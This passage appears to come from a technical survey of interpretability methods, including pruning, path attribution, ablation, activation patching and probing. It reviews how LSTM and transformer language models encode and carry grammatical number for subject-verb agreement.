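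Singular subjects do, however, supply some evidence. The figures in the table include the decoder bias, which is higher on average for plural verbs. Without it, accuracy under IN rises from 73.3% to 91.3% on "The boy greets" and from 90.3% to 99.3% on SP sentences. So the inside part of "boy" favours "greets" in most sentences, but sometimes too weakly to outweigh the decoder bias.

### Why the default is surprising

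The LSTM defaults to the singular even though the plural forms of the test verbs occurred over five times as often in the training text. The decoder bias favors the plural, in line with these frequencies, but the biases in the gates and the candidate content favor the singular.

A possible explanation is that most of these plural forms were not agreeing with a plural subject. Besides serving as infinitives, the same forms often occur as nouns, as Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues point out in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The decoder bias is the same in every context, so it would reflect the total count of each form across all its uses. The rest of the network responds to context, and might have learned that the singular is a good guess where a third-person verb is expected. Jumelet and colleagues did not test this explanation.

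A singular default is another possible explanation for why this network does worse on SP sentences than on PS sentences. If only plural nouns supply strong evidence, a plural attractor will interfere more than a singular one. People make more agreement errors with plural attractors too. But the explanation may not extend to other languages, since the 2020 study found that LSTMs trained on Italian did better on SP than on PS.

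Pronouns showed a similar default. Jumelet and colleagues gave the network sentence beginnings such as "The father likes the woman, because" and compared "he" with "she". The constants and the decoder bias together favoured "he" in every sentence. The full network favoured "he" in 84.6% of cases even when both people had stereotypically female jobs. "He" occurred nearly four times as often as "she" in training, so here the default is the more frequent form. Frequency alone therefore does not determine which form becomes the default.

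### How far the numbers depend on convention

The results above are averages over all orderings of the inputs. This table compares them with the results Jumelet and colleagues got when the bias always entered first.

| Sentences | IN, all orders | IN, bias first | ¬INTERCEPT, all orders | ¬INTERCEPT, bias first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 73.3 | 100 | 69.7 | 7.7 |
| The boys greet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 65.7 |
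| SP | 90.3 | 91.7 | 60.5 | 14.3 |
| PS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.7 |

Three findings hold under both conventions. The constants alone favour the singular (with the bias first, INTERCEPT\* scores 100% on SP and 0% on PS). The subject's part alone is enough for the plural verb in PS sentences. Removing the biases hurts singular sentences much more than plural ones.

Both the size and the direction of the effect depend on which orders are included. With all orders, a singular subject without the biases favours the singular verb in 60.5% of SP sentences. With the bias first, it favours the plural verb in 85.7% of them. The claim that plural verbs do not need the biases also fails with the bias first, because accuracy on "The boys greet" drops to 65.7%. The 73.3% for "The boy greets", which was the best evidence that a singular subject is not enough by itself, rises to 100%.

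The decoder bias may explain part of the difference, because the paper doesn't state whether the bias-first results include it. But leaving it out of the other results would raise the 60.5% to 83.5%, which is even further from 14.3%.

### Pruning and interventions

Jumelet and colleagues describe their results in causal terms. They write that β is the part of an activation that the chosen phrase "caused", and that the accuracies show "a strong causal relation between plural subjects and verbs".

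But pruning is not an intervention in the usual sense, because the network never runs with a changed activation.

Pruning is equivalent to replacing the last hidden state with β, since the decoder would then produce exactly the logits that the researcher computes. But only the decoder comes after that state, and it just multiplies and adds, so no gate can respond to the change. Moreover, the method constructs β, and there may be no sentence that would produce this vector.

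INTERCEPT\*'s score of 0.0% on PS sentences therefore means that the part of the logits the method assigns to the constants, together with the decoder bias, favours the singular. It does not show which verb the network would choose without information about the subject's number. Testing that requires removing the information and running the network again.

### Following number along paths

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied the same network and sentence types with a different attribution method, then tested the result with an intervention. Their method uses gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly.

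They first isolate the subject's number. The network represents each word as a vector, and they treat the midpoint between the vectors of "boy" and "boys" as a version of the noun without number. The difference between the vector of "boys" and this midpoint represents plural number.

Next, they move in small steps from the midpoint to "boys" and average the gradient of q, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Multiplying this average by the difference between the two vectors gives the attribution of the subject's number. In this procedure, called integrated gradients, the attributions add up to the change in q between the midpoint and "boys". If q is 3.0 with "boys" and −0.5 with the midpoint, the attributions add up to 3.5.

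The last step divides the attribution among paths through the network. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of the gradients along its steps:

∂q/∂x = Σ over paths of (product of ∂next/∂previous along the path)

The cell update multiplies the input gate i by the new content c̃. If i is 0.9 and c̃ is 0.5, and the subject's number changes i at a rate of 0.1 and c̃ at a rate of 0.4, then the path through the gate contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the product's rate of change, and the path through the content contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

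This approach handles gates differently from contextual decomposition. If "keys" closes the input gate to the number of "cabinet", the effect appears as a separate path from "keys" through that gate, whereas IN leaves that effect in the outside part.

A sentence has 16 paths from subject to verb when no words separate them. Adding "near the car" raises the number to 6,946, and also adding an adverb ("The boy near the car kindly greets") raises it to 41,561. In every condition, the same kind of path had the largest positive attribution. It runs from the subject through the first layer's candidate content, cell state and hidden state, then through the second layer's candidate content into its cell state. It stays there until the last word before the verb, where it leaves through the hidden state.

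Lu and colleagues call this the primary path. It carries 47% of the positive attribution in "The boy greets" and 33% in "The boys greet", but only 10% and 5% when a prepositional phrase follows the subject. Even 5% is far more than the roughly 0.014% that each of the 6,946 paths would get from an even division. But in the sentences with a prepositional phrase, other paths together carry at least 90% of the positive attribution.

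The number of the second noun travels along a similar path. Its effect is positive if it matches the subject's number and usually negative if it doesn't. The share of the subject's primary path is the same with or without an attractor. Lu and colleagues therefore argue that errors occur because the attractor outweighs the subject, not because the network loses the subject's number.

Two of the 650 units in the second layer's cell state carried the most attribution. Lakretz and colleagues had found the same two by setting one unit at a time to zero. But the two methods give different results for "The boy greets", where the paths through these units have high attribution but removing either unit does little harm. Lu and colleagues take this as a weakness of ablation. A more natural reading is that other units also hold the number over short distances, so the network can do without either of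 these two.

The paper also suggests a plural default, whereas Jumelet and colleagues found a singular one. The primary path has a smaller share of the attribution for plural subjects. Lu and colleagues suggest that the frequency of plural verb forms provides a "default signal", so less attribution needs to concentrate on the path. This evidence is weak because a share measures how concentrated the attribution is, not how strong it is. Also, a default would appear in the value of q at the midpoint (the −0.5 in the example above), which the method subtracts before it assigns any credit.

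### Keeping only chosen paths

To test the primary path, Lu and colleagues reran the network with changed activations. They let the network compute the candidate contents on the chosen paths as usual and fixed the other gates and candidate contents at their averages over all samples. They used averages because a gate set to zero blocks everything passing through it. They also did the reverse, fixing the contents on the chosen paths and leaving the rest free. The table gives accuracy in percent for sentences with a prepositional phrase.

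| What the network still computes | SS | SP | PS | PP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95 | 74 | 80 | 97 | 87 |
| Everything except the second noun's path | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Everything except the subject's path | 77 | 36 | 24 | 66 | 51 |
| Everything except both paths | 66 | 64 | 34 | 39 | 51 |
| Only the subject's path | 71 | 75 | 69 | 68 | 70 |
| Only both paths | 93 | 64 | 40 | 76 | 68 |
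| Only the second noun's path | 77 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 48 |

The full model scored 74% and 80% on the attractor sentences, lower than the 87.2% and 92.0% that Lakretz and colleagues reported for the same network. The paper does not explain the difference.

Blocking the attractor's path raises accuracy by 20 points on SP sentences and by 12 on PS sentences. The pruning results suggested that the network does better on these sentences without the attractor, and this intervention confirms it. On PP sentences, where the second noun agrees with the subject, blocking its path lowers accuracy from 97% to 91%, so the network normally uses that noun even though the verb's number does not grammatically depend on it.

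Blocking the subject's primary path by fixing the subject's candidate contents reduces accuracy to chance. However, this also blocks every other path through those contents, including paths that move up to the second layer at a later word. The drop therefore shows that the contents matter, but not that the primary path matters by itself.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the primary paths account for most of the network's handling of agreement. This seems too strong to me if "most" refers to accuracy.

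With only the subject's path, the network scores 70%. Chance is 50% and the full network scores 87%, so the path recovers a little over half of the full network's accuracy above chance.

The test also provides evidence about the default, although the paper does not discuss this. When the network computes everything except both paths, it loses most of its information about the number of either noun. It is then right on 66% and 64% of the sentences with singular subjects and on 34% and 39% of those with plural subjects, so it chooses the singular verb about 64% of the time whether the subject is singular or plural. This supports a singular default in the same network, but a much weaker one than the near-total preference that INTERCEPT\* gives. The two results need not conflict, because pruning keeps the gates as they were in the original run, while this test fixes most of them at averages.

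Listing every path is impossible in larger models. BERT, a transformer that fills in a masked word, has at least 100 billion paths for a sentence of ordinary length. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, therefore build a path one step at a time, always adding the most influential step. They set everything outside the chosen paths to zero. On agreement across a prepositional phrase, BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 96% when they preserved whole vectors along the paths, and to 65% when they preserved single attention heads or direct connections between layers. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) looks for the single strongest path instead, and reports that in BERT this path is stronger from the subject than from attractors.

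### Other tests of the singular default

The 2020 study of Italian by Lakretz and colleagues provides more direct evidence from interventions. They trained 19 LSTMs in addition to an existing one and set the most important number units in each to zero. In all 20 networks, zeroing fewer than four units reduced accuracy on PS sentences to chance. Zeroing more units reduced average accuracy to around 10%, so the networks chose the singular verb in about nine sentences out of ten. The same procedure showed no default for grammatical gender.

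However, setting a unit to zero does not always remove information about number. Some of these units are active for only one number. If a unit is active for plural subjects and near zero for singular ones, setting it to zero signals a singular subject to the rest of the network. In addition, one of the two main units in the English network matters only for singular subjects, so the singular cannot be purely a default there.

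Recent work on transformers supports the same conclusion. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a short list of active features. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made Pythia-70M produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. The corresponding singular features had less effect. Results were similar for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and leave the singular unmarked, although the autoencoders may just have captured the singular less well. They also found some features on plural nouns that could be changed without affecting the verb.

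Behavioural evidence is mixed. In *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), an LSTM was more accurate with singular nouns than with plural ones, whether a noun had appeared twice or 100 times in training. But in *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 small GPT-2 models, which favoured plural verbs early in training. The preference disappeared in simple sentences but persisted in questions and relative clauses. A network's choices depend on all its constant terms together, and in the LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues decomposed, the decoder bias favours the plural while the other biases favour the singular. A model that prefers plural verbs in its output could therefore still have a singular default internally.

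## What an intervention measures

To rerun their LSTM with most of its gates fixed, Lu and colleagues had to choose values for those gates, and they used averages rather than zeros. This choice of replacement value is the main difference between one kind of intervention and another. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, use a single formula for all of them, the indirect effect:

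IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

Here x is the input, such as "The key to the cabinet", and m is the quantity of interest, such as the agreement gap. V is a component and v is its normal value on x. do(V = v′) means the researcher sets the component to v′ and computes the rest of the network with that value. Mueller and colleagues warn that which components appear important depends on the choice of v′.

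### Five ways to change an activation

Suppose an attention head at "cabinet" outputs a single number, 1 after "The key to the cabinet" and 5 after "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose also that the gap, the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are", equals 6 minus twice this number. The gap is then 4 for the singular subject and −4 for the plural one. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes the head's output on the singular sentence.

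| Intervention | Head's output | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 6 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 0 |
| Patching from the plural sentence | 5 | −4 |

**Zero ablation** replaces the activation with 0. In this example the gap rises, so the model's output shifts further toward "is", even though the head no longer carries any information about the subject. This happens because 0 is further from the plural value than the normal singular value is, so it acts as an exaggerated singular rather than a neutral value.

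**Mean ablation** replaces the activation with its average over a set of sentences. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, the average is 3 and the gap disappears. The balance matters because the average over singular sentences alone is 1, and inserting 1 would change nothing. Mean ablation also preserves whatever is the same in every sentence of the set. If all the sentences follow one template, a head that signals only that a verb comes next has the same output in all of them, so mean ablation keeps that signal, which zero ablation would remove.

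**Activation patching** replaces the component's value with its value on another input, here the other half of the minimal pair. Ablation removes information about number, while patching substitutes the opposite number, so a patch can reverse the model's choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. If the replacement came from "The dogs near the river", a change in the gap could be due to the subject's number or to the different words.

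**Path patching** limits the change to one route through the network. Yao and colleagues use a version of it to find which attention head carries a given neuron's signal. They patch the neuron at the subject and measure the effect, then patch it again while holding fixed what a particular head reads from the subject's position. If the gap falls from 3.5 to 2.5 in the first run but only to 3.3 in the second, then 0.8 of the total effect of 1.0 passes through that head and 0.2 takes other routes.

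The last kind of intervention **changes an activation along one direction only**. The activation of a head is usually a vector rather than a single number (256 numbers in Pythia-1b), and the subject's number may correspond to one direction v in that space. If v has length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

The intervention sets the vector's component along v to its value on the source sentence and leaves the other 255 dimensions unchanged. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it makes the model give the source sentence's answer.

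### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A raw change in the gap is hard to compare between models, because a drop of 1.0 matters more when the gap starts at 1.5 than when it starts at 6. Yao and colleagues therefore turn the results of mean ablation and patching into two fractions:

Necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

Sufficiency = (G_base − G_patched) / (G_base − G_source)

G_base is the gap on the original sentences, and G_source is the gap on the sentences paired with them. The denominator of sufficiency is the full effect of changing "key" to "keys" in the input. Sufficiency is the share of that effect produced by changing the component alone.

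The same change in the gap can score differently on the two scales. Suppose G_base is 3.5 and G_source is −3.5. An ablation that brings the gap to 0 gives a necessity of 100%, but a patch that does the same gives a sufficiency of only 50%, because a complete switch would take the gap to −3.5. Either score can be negative, as in the zero ablation above, where the gap rose from 4 to 6.

If a component has high necessity and low sufficiency, the model needs it for agreement, but it does not determine the verb's number by itself. High necessity can also be a sign of general damage. Yao and colleagues found that ablating the first layer's MLP at the subject was "globally destructive", and left it out of the part of the network they analysed. They suggest that this MLP may construct the representation of number. An ablation that damages everything can't confirm this. A patch is a better test, because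 the inserted value comes from a working run on a nearly identical sentence.

A component with low necessity and high sufficiency carries the subject's number and can change the verb, but the model can still produce the correct verb form without it. This usually means other components carry the number too.

Faithfulness tests a whole circuit, which is a set of components that supposedly produces the behaviour. The researcher keeps the circuit intact and ablates everything else:

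Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the score of the full model, m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the score with everything ablated. If the gap is 3.5 in the full model, 2.9 with only the circuit intact and 0.3 with everything ablated, then faithfulness is 2.6 / 3.2, or 81%. In Lu and colleagues' test, with accuracy as the score and chance as the baseline, the LSTM that kept only the subject's path had a faithfulness of about 54%.

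The whole model has a faithfulness of 100% by definition, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues therefore list sparsity alongside faithfulness as a criterion for a good explanation. They also list generality, meaning that the explanation holds for a wide range of inputs, and selectivity, meaning that it covers the behaviour in question and little else.

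Yao and colleagues prefer sufficiency to faithfulness because it is hard to define what lies outside a circuit, especially when the circuit is a single component. Everything outside one neuron is nearly the whole network, and ablating it would destroy agreement whatever the neuron does. Sufficiency avoids this problem because the rest of the network keeps running.

### When two components do the same job

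Suppose that two heads can each supply a gap of 3 in favour of "is", and that the total cannot exceed 3:

G = min(3, a₁ + a₂)

With both heads at 3, the gap is 3. Ablating either head leaves 3 from the other, so the gap does not change and each head has a necessity of 0%. Ablating both reduces the gap to 0, so the pair has a necessity of 100%. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither head matters.

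Faithfulness can't reveal the problem either. A circuit that contains only the first head still produces a gap of 3, so its faithfulness is 100% although it omits half of the mechanism. Researchers therefore also check whether a circuit is complete, which the one-head circuit is not. Ablating a complete circuit does as much damage as ablating everything in the part of the network under study.

Patching would detect these two heads. Suppose each head supplies −3 after a plural subject and the total cannot go below −3. Patching one head's plural output into the singular run gives 3 − 3 = 0, a sufficiency of 50%. But patching also misses the second head if it is a dormant backup, which outputs 0 while the first head works and supplies 3 when the first head is missing. The backup outputs 0 on both halves of the minimal pair, so the patch replaces 0 with 0.

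Dormant backups exist in real models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three main heads that help write the name and eight backups for them. Ablating the three main heads reduced the correct name's advantage, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

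To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the normal model and once with the main heads already ablated, and rank the heads by the increase. In the dormant-backup example, ablating the second head has an effect of 0 while the first is present and 3 once the first is ablated. Ablating an irrelevant head has an effect of 0 both times.

The researchers score the ranking by the chance that it places a known backup head above some other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Their ranking scored 0.941, while the best attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665. When they removed the main heads and froze the heads they had found at their normal outputs, the advantage of the correct name fell sharply, so these heads do perform the repair. To use the method, a researcher must already know the main heads.

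Redundancy can also spread over many components. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models on pictures that conflict with the answer the model would otherwise give. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads push the output towards that answer. Among the examples whose answer changed when all 21 heads were ablated together, 85.5% did not change when any one of them was ablated alone. Redundancy varies a lot between models, though. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

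Even where the effect was spread out, ablating a single head reduced the expected answer's advantage by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. A test that counted only changed answers would have missed this reduction.

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of components in GPT-2 small using tests of gender bias. They subtracted the two single effects from each pair's joint effect, which would give zero if the effects added up. The difference was positive for some pairs and negative for others, so the sum of single effects can be too small, as with the two redundant heads, or too large, as when two components do the same damage and the sum includes it twice.

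A strong neuron can also mask the effects of weaker ones, which Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) call "overtopping" in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2-7B normally solves, replacing 475 output channels of one MLP layer with their averages cut accuracy to 1% or less. Replacing just one of those channels cut it to 3% or less. Two others each caused errors on between 2% and 15% of problems when replaced alone, but the group result doesn't show their effects because the strong channel already removes almost all the correct answers.

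*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a general property of activation patching. The indirect effect of one component also includes interactions, which measure how much that component's effect depends on the state of the others. Vaidyanathan et al. prove that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and are negligible when the model is close to linear between them. The cap in the two-head example is sharply nonlinear, so the interaction there is as large as the whole gap.

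A single-component test measures a component's effect with the rest of the network unchanged. A neuron with low necessity may still carry information about number. For instance, Yao and colleagues pruned three neurons from their circuit because removing them had little effect, but these neurons might carry the same signal as the ones that remained.

### Activations the model never produces

In the first example, the head's output was always 1 or 5, so the average that mean ablation inserts, 3, never occurs in a normal run. The later layers learned to handle 1 and 5, and their response to 3 may not show how they use the head. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to interventions in general. The paper tests three common methods, including DAS, and finds that all of them produce activations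 that differ from natural ones.

Even a patch made entirely of natural values can have this problem. Suppose natural activations are pairs of numbers within a distance of 1 from the origin, the source is (1, 0), and the original activation is (0, 1). Patching only the first number produces (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore not a natural activation, even though each number occurs in natural activations.

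Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if the later layers do not respond to it. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal runs, because the intervention can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim. Anyone explaining the model's normal behaviour needs to know which pathway produces the verb, but this may not matter if the aim is only to control the verb.

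*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that changing a single direction is especially prone to this problem. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. The second is 0 for every normal sentence, but if it were nonzero, the model would add four times its value to the gap. Neither number contributes to agreement in normal sentences.

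Suppose a researcher patches from plural to singular along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The singular activation is (1, 0) and the plural one is (−1, 0), so the formula above gives (0, −1), and the gap falls by 4. The patch used the difference in the first coordinate, which the model does not read, to change the second, which is normally inactive. The fall in the gap can therefore make it look as if v is where the model stores grammatical number.

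Patching the whole activation reveals the mistake in this example, because it gives (−1, 0), which has no effect on the gap. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found about the same sufficiency for the whole head (68%) as for the single direction they located in it (71%), which is evidence against this kind of illusion.

One reply to the objection is to replace an activation with its mean instead of zero, which keeps it closer to its normal range, though not necessarily at a value that occurs. Sovrano and colleagues instead used the observed value closest to the mean. This gives each neuron a value it actually takes, but the combination of values across neurons may not occur. The method also doesn't suit a head whose output is always 1 or 5, because any observed value signals either singular or plural.

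Minimal pairs help more because the patched value comes from a real run, and the two runs differ only in the subject's number. The result is still a mixed state, in which one head carries the plural signal while the others carry the singular one.

Another reply is to repeat the intervention on random circuits of equal size. If this reduces agreement as much as intervening on the proposed circuit does, the result reflects general damage. But most components matter little for any one task, so a random set is often a weak control. Gong and colleagues built a stricter one by choosing, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backups (the average score was 0.40), so the result depended on which heads were missing.

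None of these replies rules out a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for such pathways directly, with number agreement as one of their tasks. They added artificial pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on every test sentence but can become active when an intervention pushes the later layers out of their normal range. Liu and Chen counted an intervention as successful if the model chose the source sentence's answer, then switched the pathways off to see which successes had depended on them.

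An activation's distance from normal ones was a poor warning sign of a misleading success. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a value lies from the average relative to the usual spread. For agreement in GPT-2 small, this distance separated misleading successes from genuine ones fairly well, with scores of 0.68 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. In Qwen2.5-7B the scores were 0.28 to 0.32, so the misleading activations were usually closer to normal than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that an added pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a large one.

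Their own test instead limits each MLP neuron in the later layers to its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. In the original models, without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions lost more than a typical gap, and for agreement the share rounded to zero.

The same test caught 80% to 94% of the misleading successes when the added pathways drove neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The low rates in the original models are therefore reassuring about the first kind of hidden pathway, but they are almost no evidence about the second.

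The results also give a reason to trust a full patch more than a direction found by training. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on GPT-2 small with the added pathways present, at most about 7% of its successes on agreement relied mainly on those pathways. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was between 47% and 76% for the three types of pathway that their test can detect. When they trained DAS on the original Qwen2.5-7B but excluded the direction it normally finds and the main direction of variation, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement depended on neurons outside their normal range. Full patches at the same position showed no such cases.

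### The cost of testing everything

Testing every component exhaustively takes one run per component for each example. Yao and colleagues use 400 minimal pairs to look for components in Pythia-1b. Testing one sentence from each pair takes 51,200 runs for the 128 attention heads, which is manageable. For the 131,000 neurons, it takes about 52 million runs at a single position in the sentence. Finding redundant neurons also requires testing pairs of neurons, and there are about 8.6 billion of those pairs to test for each example.

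Yan and colleagues compared two ways of selecting from the 384 attention heads of GPT-2 medium. Ranking the heads by their individual effects on a test of gender bias took about 3 minutes. A greedy search, which adds one head at a time and retests all the remaining heads at each step, took about 6 hours. The greedy search found better sets. With 40% of the heads selected, its set had an effect of 0.237, compared with 0.205 for the heads that ranked highest individually.

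The researchers also developed a faster search that patches each head by an amount between 0 and 1 and uses gradients to adjust all the amounts together. The search reached 0.233 in under 2 minutes. For larger models, it was much faster than even the ranking by single effects.

Testing neurons in groups is another way to reduce the number of runs. Sovrano and colleagues ablate a large group of neurons, discard the group if the effect is small, and otherwise split it in two and repeat. This used 2.14% of the ablations that an exhaustive test would need and found 129 of the 133 strongest neurons. It found only 791 of the 1,198 neurons above the threshold, partly because a neuron's effect can disappear within a group.

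Attribution takes even less compute, which makes it practical for drawing up a shortlist of neurons for intervention. However, a dormant backup will have a low score in the intact model and may be left off the shortlist. Computing the scores again after removing the main components can fix this. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much an attribution score changed after the removal, and recovered the known backups almost as well as by ablating every head, with a score of 0.938 compared with 0.941.

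## Locating number with probes and exhaustive tests

Researchers can choose where to intervene without using attribution scores. They can train a probe to predict the subject's number from a model's activations, and then change those activations. They can also compare activations between two kinds of sentence and pick the components whose activations differ most. In a small model, they can test every component.

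The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry in an activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "plural" if the total, w · h + b, is above zero. If the probe is accurate on sentences outside its training set, the activations contain information about number that a linear classifier can extract, but the model itself doesn't always use that information.

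### Probing an LSTM and correcting its state

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) probed the same LSTM that Lakretz, Jumelet, Lu and their colleagues studied. They ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. At every word they recorded the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates in both layers, and labelled each activation with the number of the main verb. They then trained ten probes, one for each kind of activation in each layer.

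They tested the probes separately on sentences where the network preferred the right verb and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. In the second layer, the probe for the memory cell averaged 91% accuracy when the network was right and 65% when it was wrong. The probes for the gates did slightly worse, at about 86% and 60%. In the first layer, no probe did better than 76%, even on the sentences the network got right.

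To see how the encoding changes over the sentence, they trained a separate probe at each word and tested it at all the others. On sentences the network got right, probes trained at words between the subject and verb worked about equally well at the other words in that span. Probes trained at the subject transferred poorly. The network apparently stores number in a different form soon after it processes the subject, so a researcher who trains a probe at "keys" and applies it at "cabinet" could wrongly conclude that the network no longer encodes number.

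On sentences the network got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. Giulianelli, Harding and their co-authors conclude that the state no longer contains information about number at that point, but a probe needs some information to be wrong more often than chance. A probe that picks up the attractor's number instead of the subject's will score below chance.

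Because the problem began at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened just after it. They used four probes, for the hidden state and memory cell of each layer, to push the activations towards the correct number, and then let the network process the rest of the sentence. The test set had 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, with words replaced by others of the same grammatical category. Without the correction, the network was right on 78.1% of the natural sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones. The researchers report "a large increase" in accuracy with the correction.

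There are only 41 natural sentences, so each additional correct answer raises accuracy by 2.4 points. The correction also requires knowing the right answer in advance to choose the direction of the change, so it is not a practical way to repair errors. It does show that later processing responds to the information the probes found.

### Ablating every unit

Lakretz and colleagues found the main number units without a probe. The network has only 1,300 units in its two layers, so they set each one to zero in turn and measured accuracy. Only two units, when zeroed, consistently reduced accuracy on the attractor sentences to around chance. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where the drop was below 10%.

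| Sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets (SS) | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets (SP) | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet (PS) | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet (PP) | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
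| Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. On the mixed Wikipedia sentences, only unit 776 made a clear difference. A search using only ordinary text would have missed unit 988, which is a good reason to test each condition separately.

Neither unit matters much in "The boy greets", because other units also hold number over short distances. To study those, the researchers trained a linear probe on the memory cells of all the other units at the subject, then tested it at later words in the attractor sentences. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random plural case above a random singular one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every singular case above every plural one. The AUC stayed fairly high for a few words and fell to 0 around the second noun.

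These other units therefore follow the most recent noun. The researchers found ten such units in the second layer. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten did.

Lakretz and colleagues observed informally that the two long-distance units nearly always hold the right number, even when the network chooses the wrong verb. A probe over a whole layer combines these two units with many that have switched to the attractor's number, so it can fail even though the correct number is still in the network. This may explain the below-chance probe accuracy in the earlier study, which used the same network.

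They also used a probe to find units that track sentence structure. They trained a regression to predict, at each word, how many phrases are still open, and it explained 85% of the variance on new data. They then ablated the units with unusually large weights together, and accuracy fell on most of the attractor sentences.

One of these units, number 1150, is active from the subject until the verb. Its connections to both number units are strongly positive at the forget gates and strongly negative at the input gates, so while active it pushes the number units toward keeping their stored values and blocking input from new nouns. The evidence for this role comes from the unit's activity and weights, since the ablation removed all the structure-tracking units at once.

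### Testing neurons in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the exhaustive approach to transformers, mainly GPT-2. They first measured how much the verb depends on the subject's number. Let r be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They replaced the subject with its other form ("author" with "authors"), kept the same two verb forms in the ratio, and computed the total effect:

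Total effect = r(after the swap) / r(before the swap) − 1

If the model makes the right form 50 times as probable as the wrong one with either subject, r is 1/50 before the swap and 50 after it, so the total effect is 2,499. For a single sentence, adding 1 to the total effect and then taking the logarithm gives the difference between the agreement gaps for the singular and plural subjects.

When the verb directly followed the subject, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. It was higher with adverbs before the verb and lower with attractor phrases. Because the researchers averaged the ratios rather than their logarithms, a few sentences on which the model is very confident can dominate these figures.

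Next, they patched one neuron at a time with its value from the swapped sentence. In this study a neuron is one dimension of a layer's vector, so GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 in each of its 24 layers. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and reported the average effect of the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer.

When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects grew steadily towards the top layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues infer that GPT-2 has one mechanism for adjacent subjects and verbs and another for separated ones.

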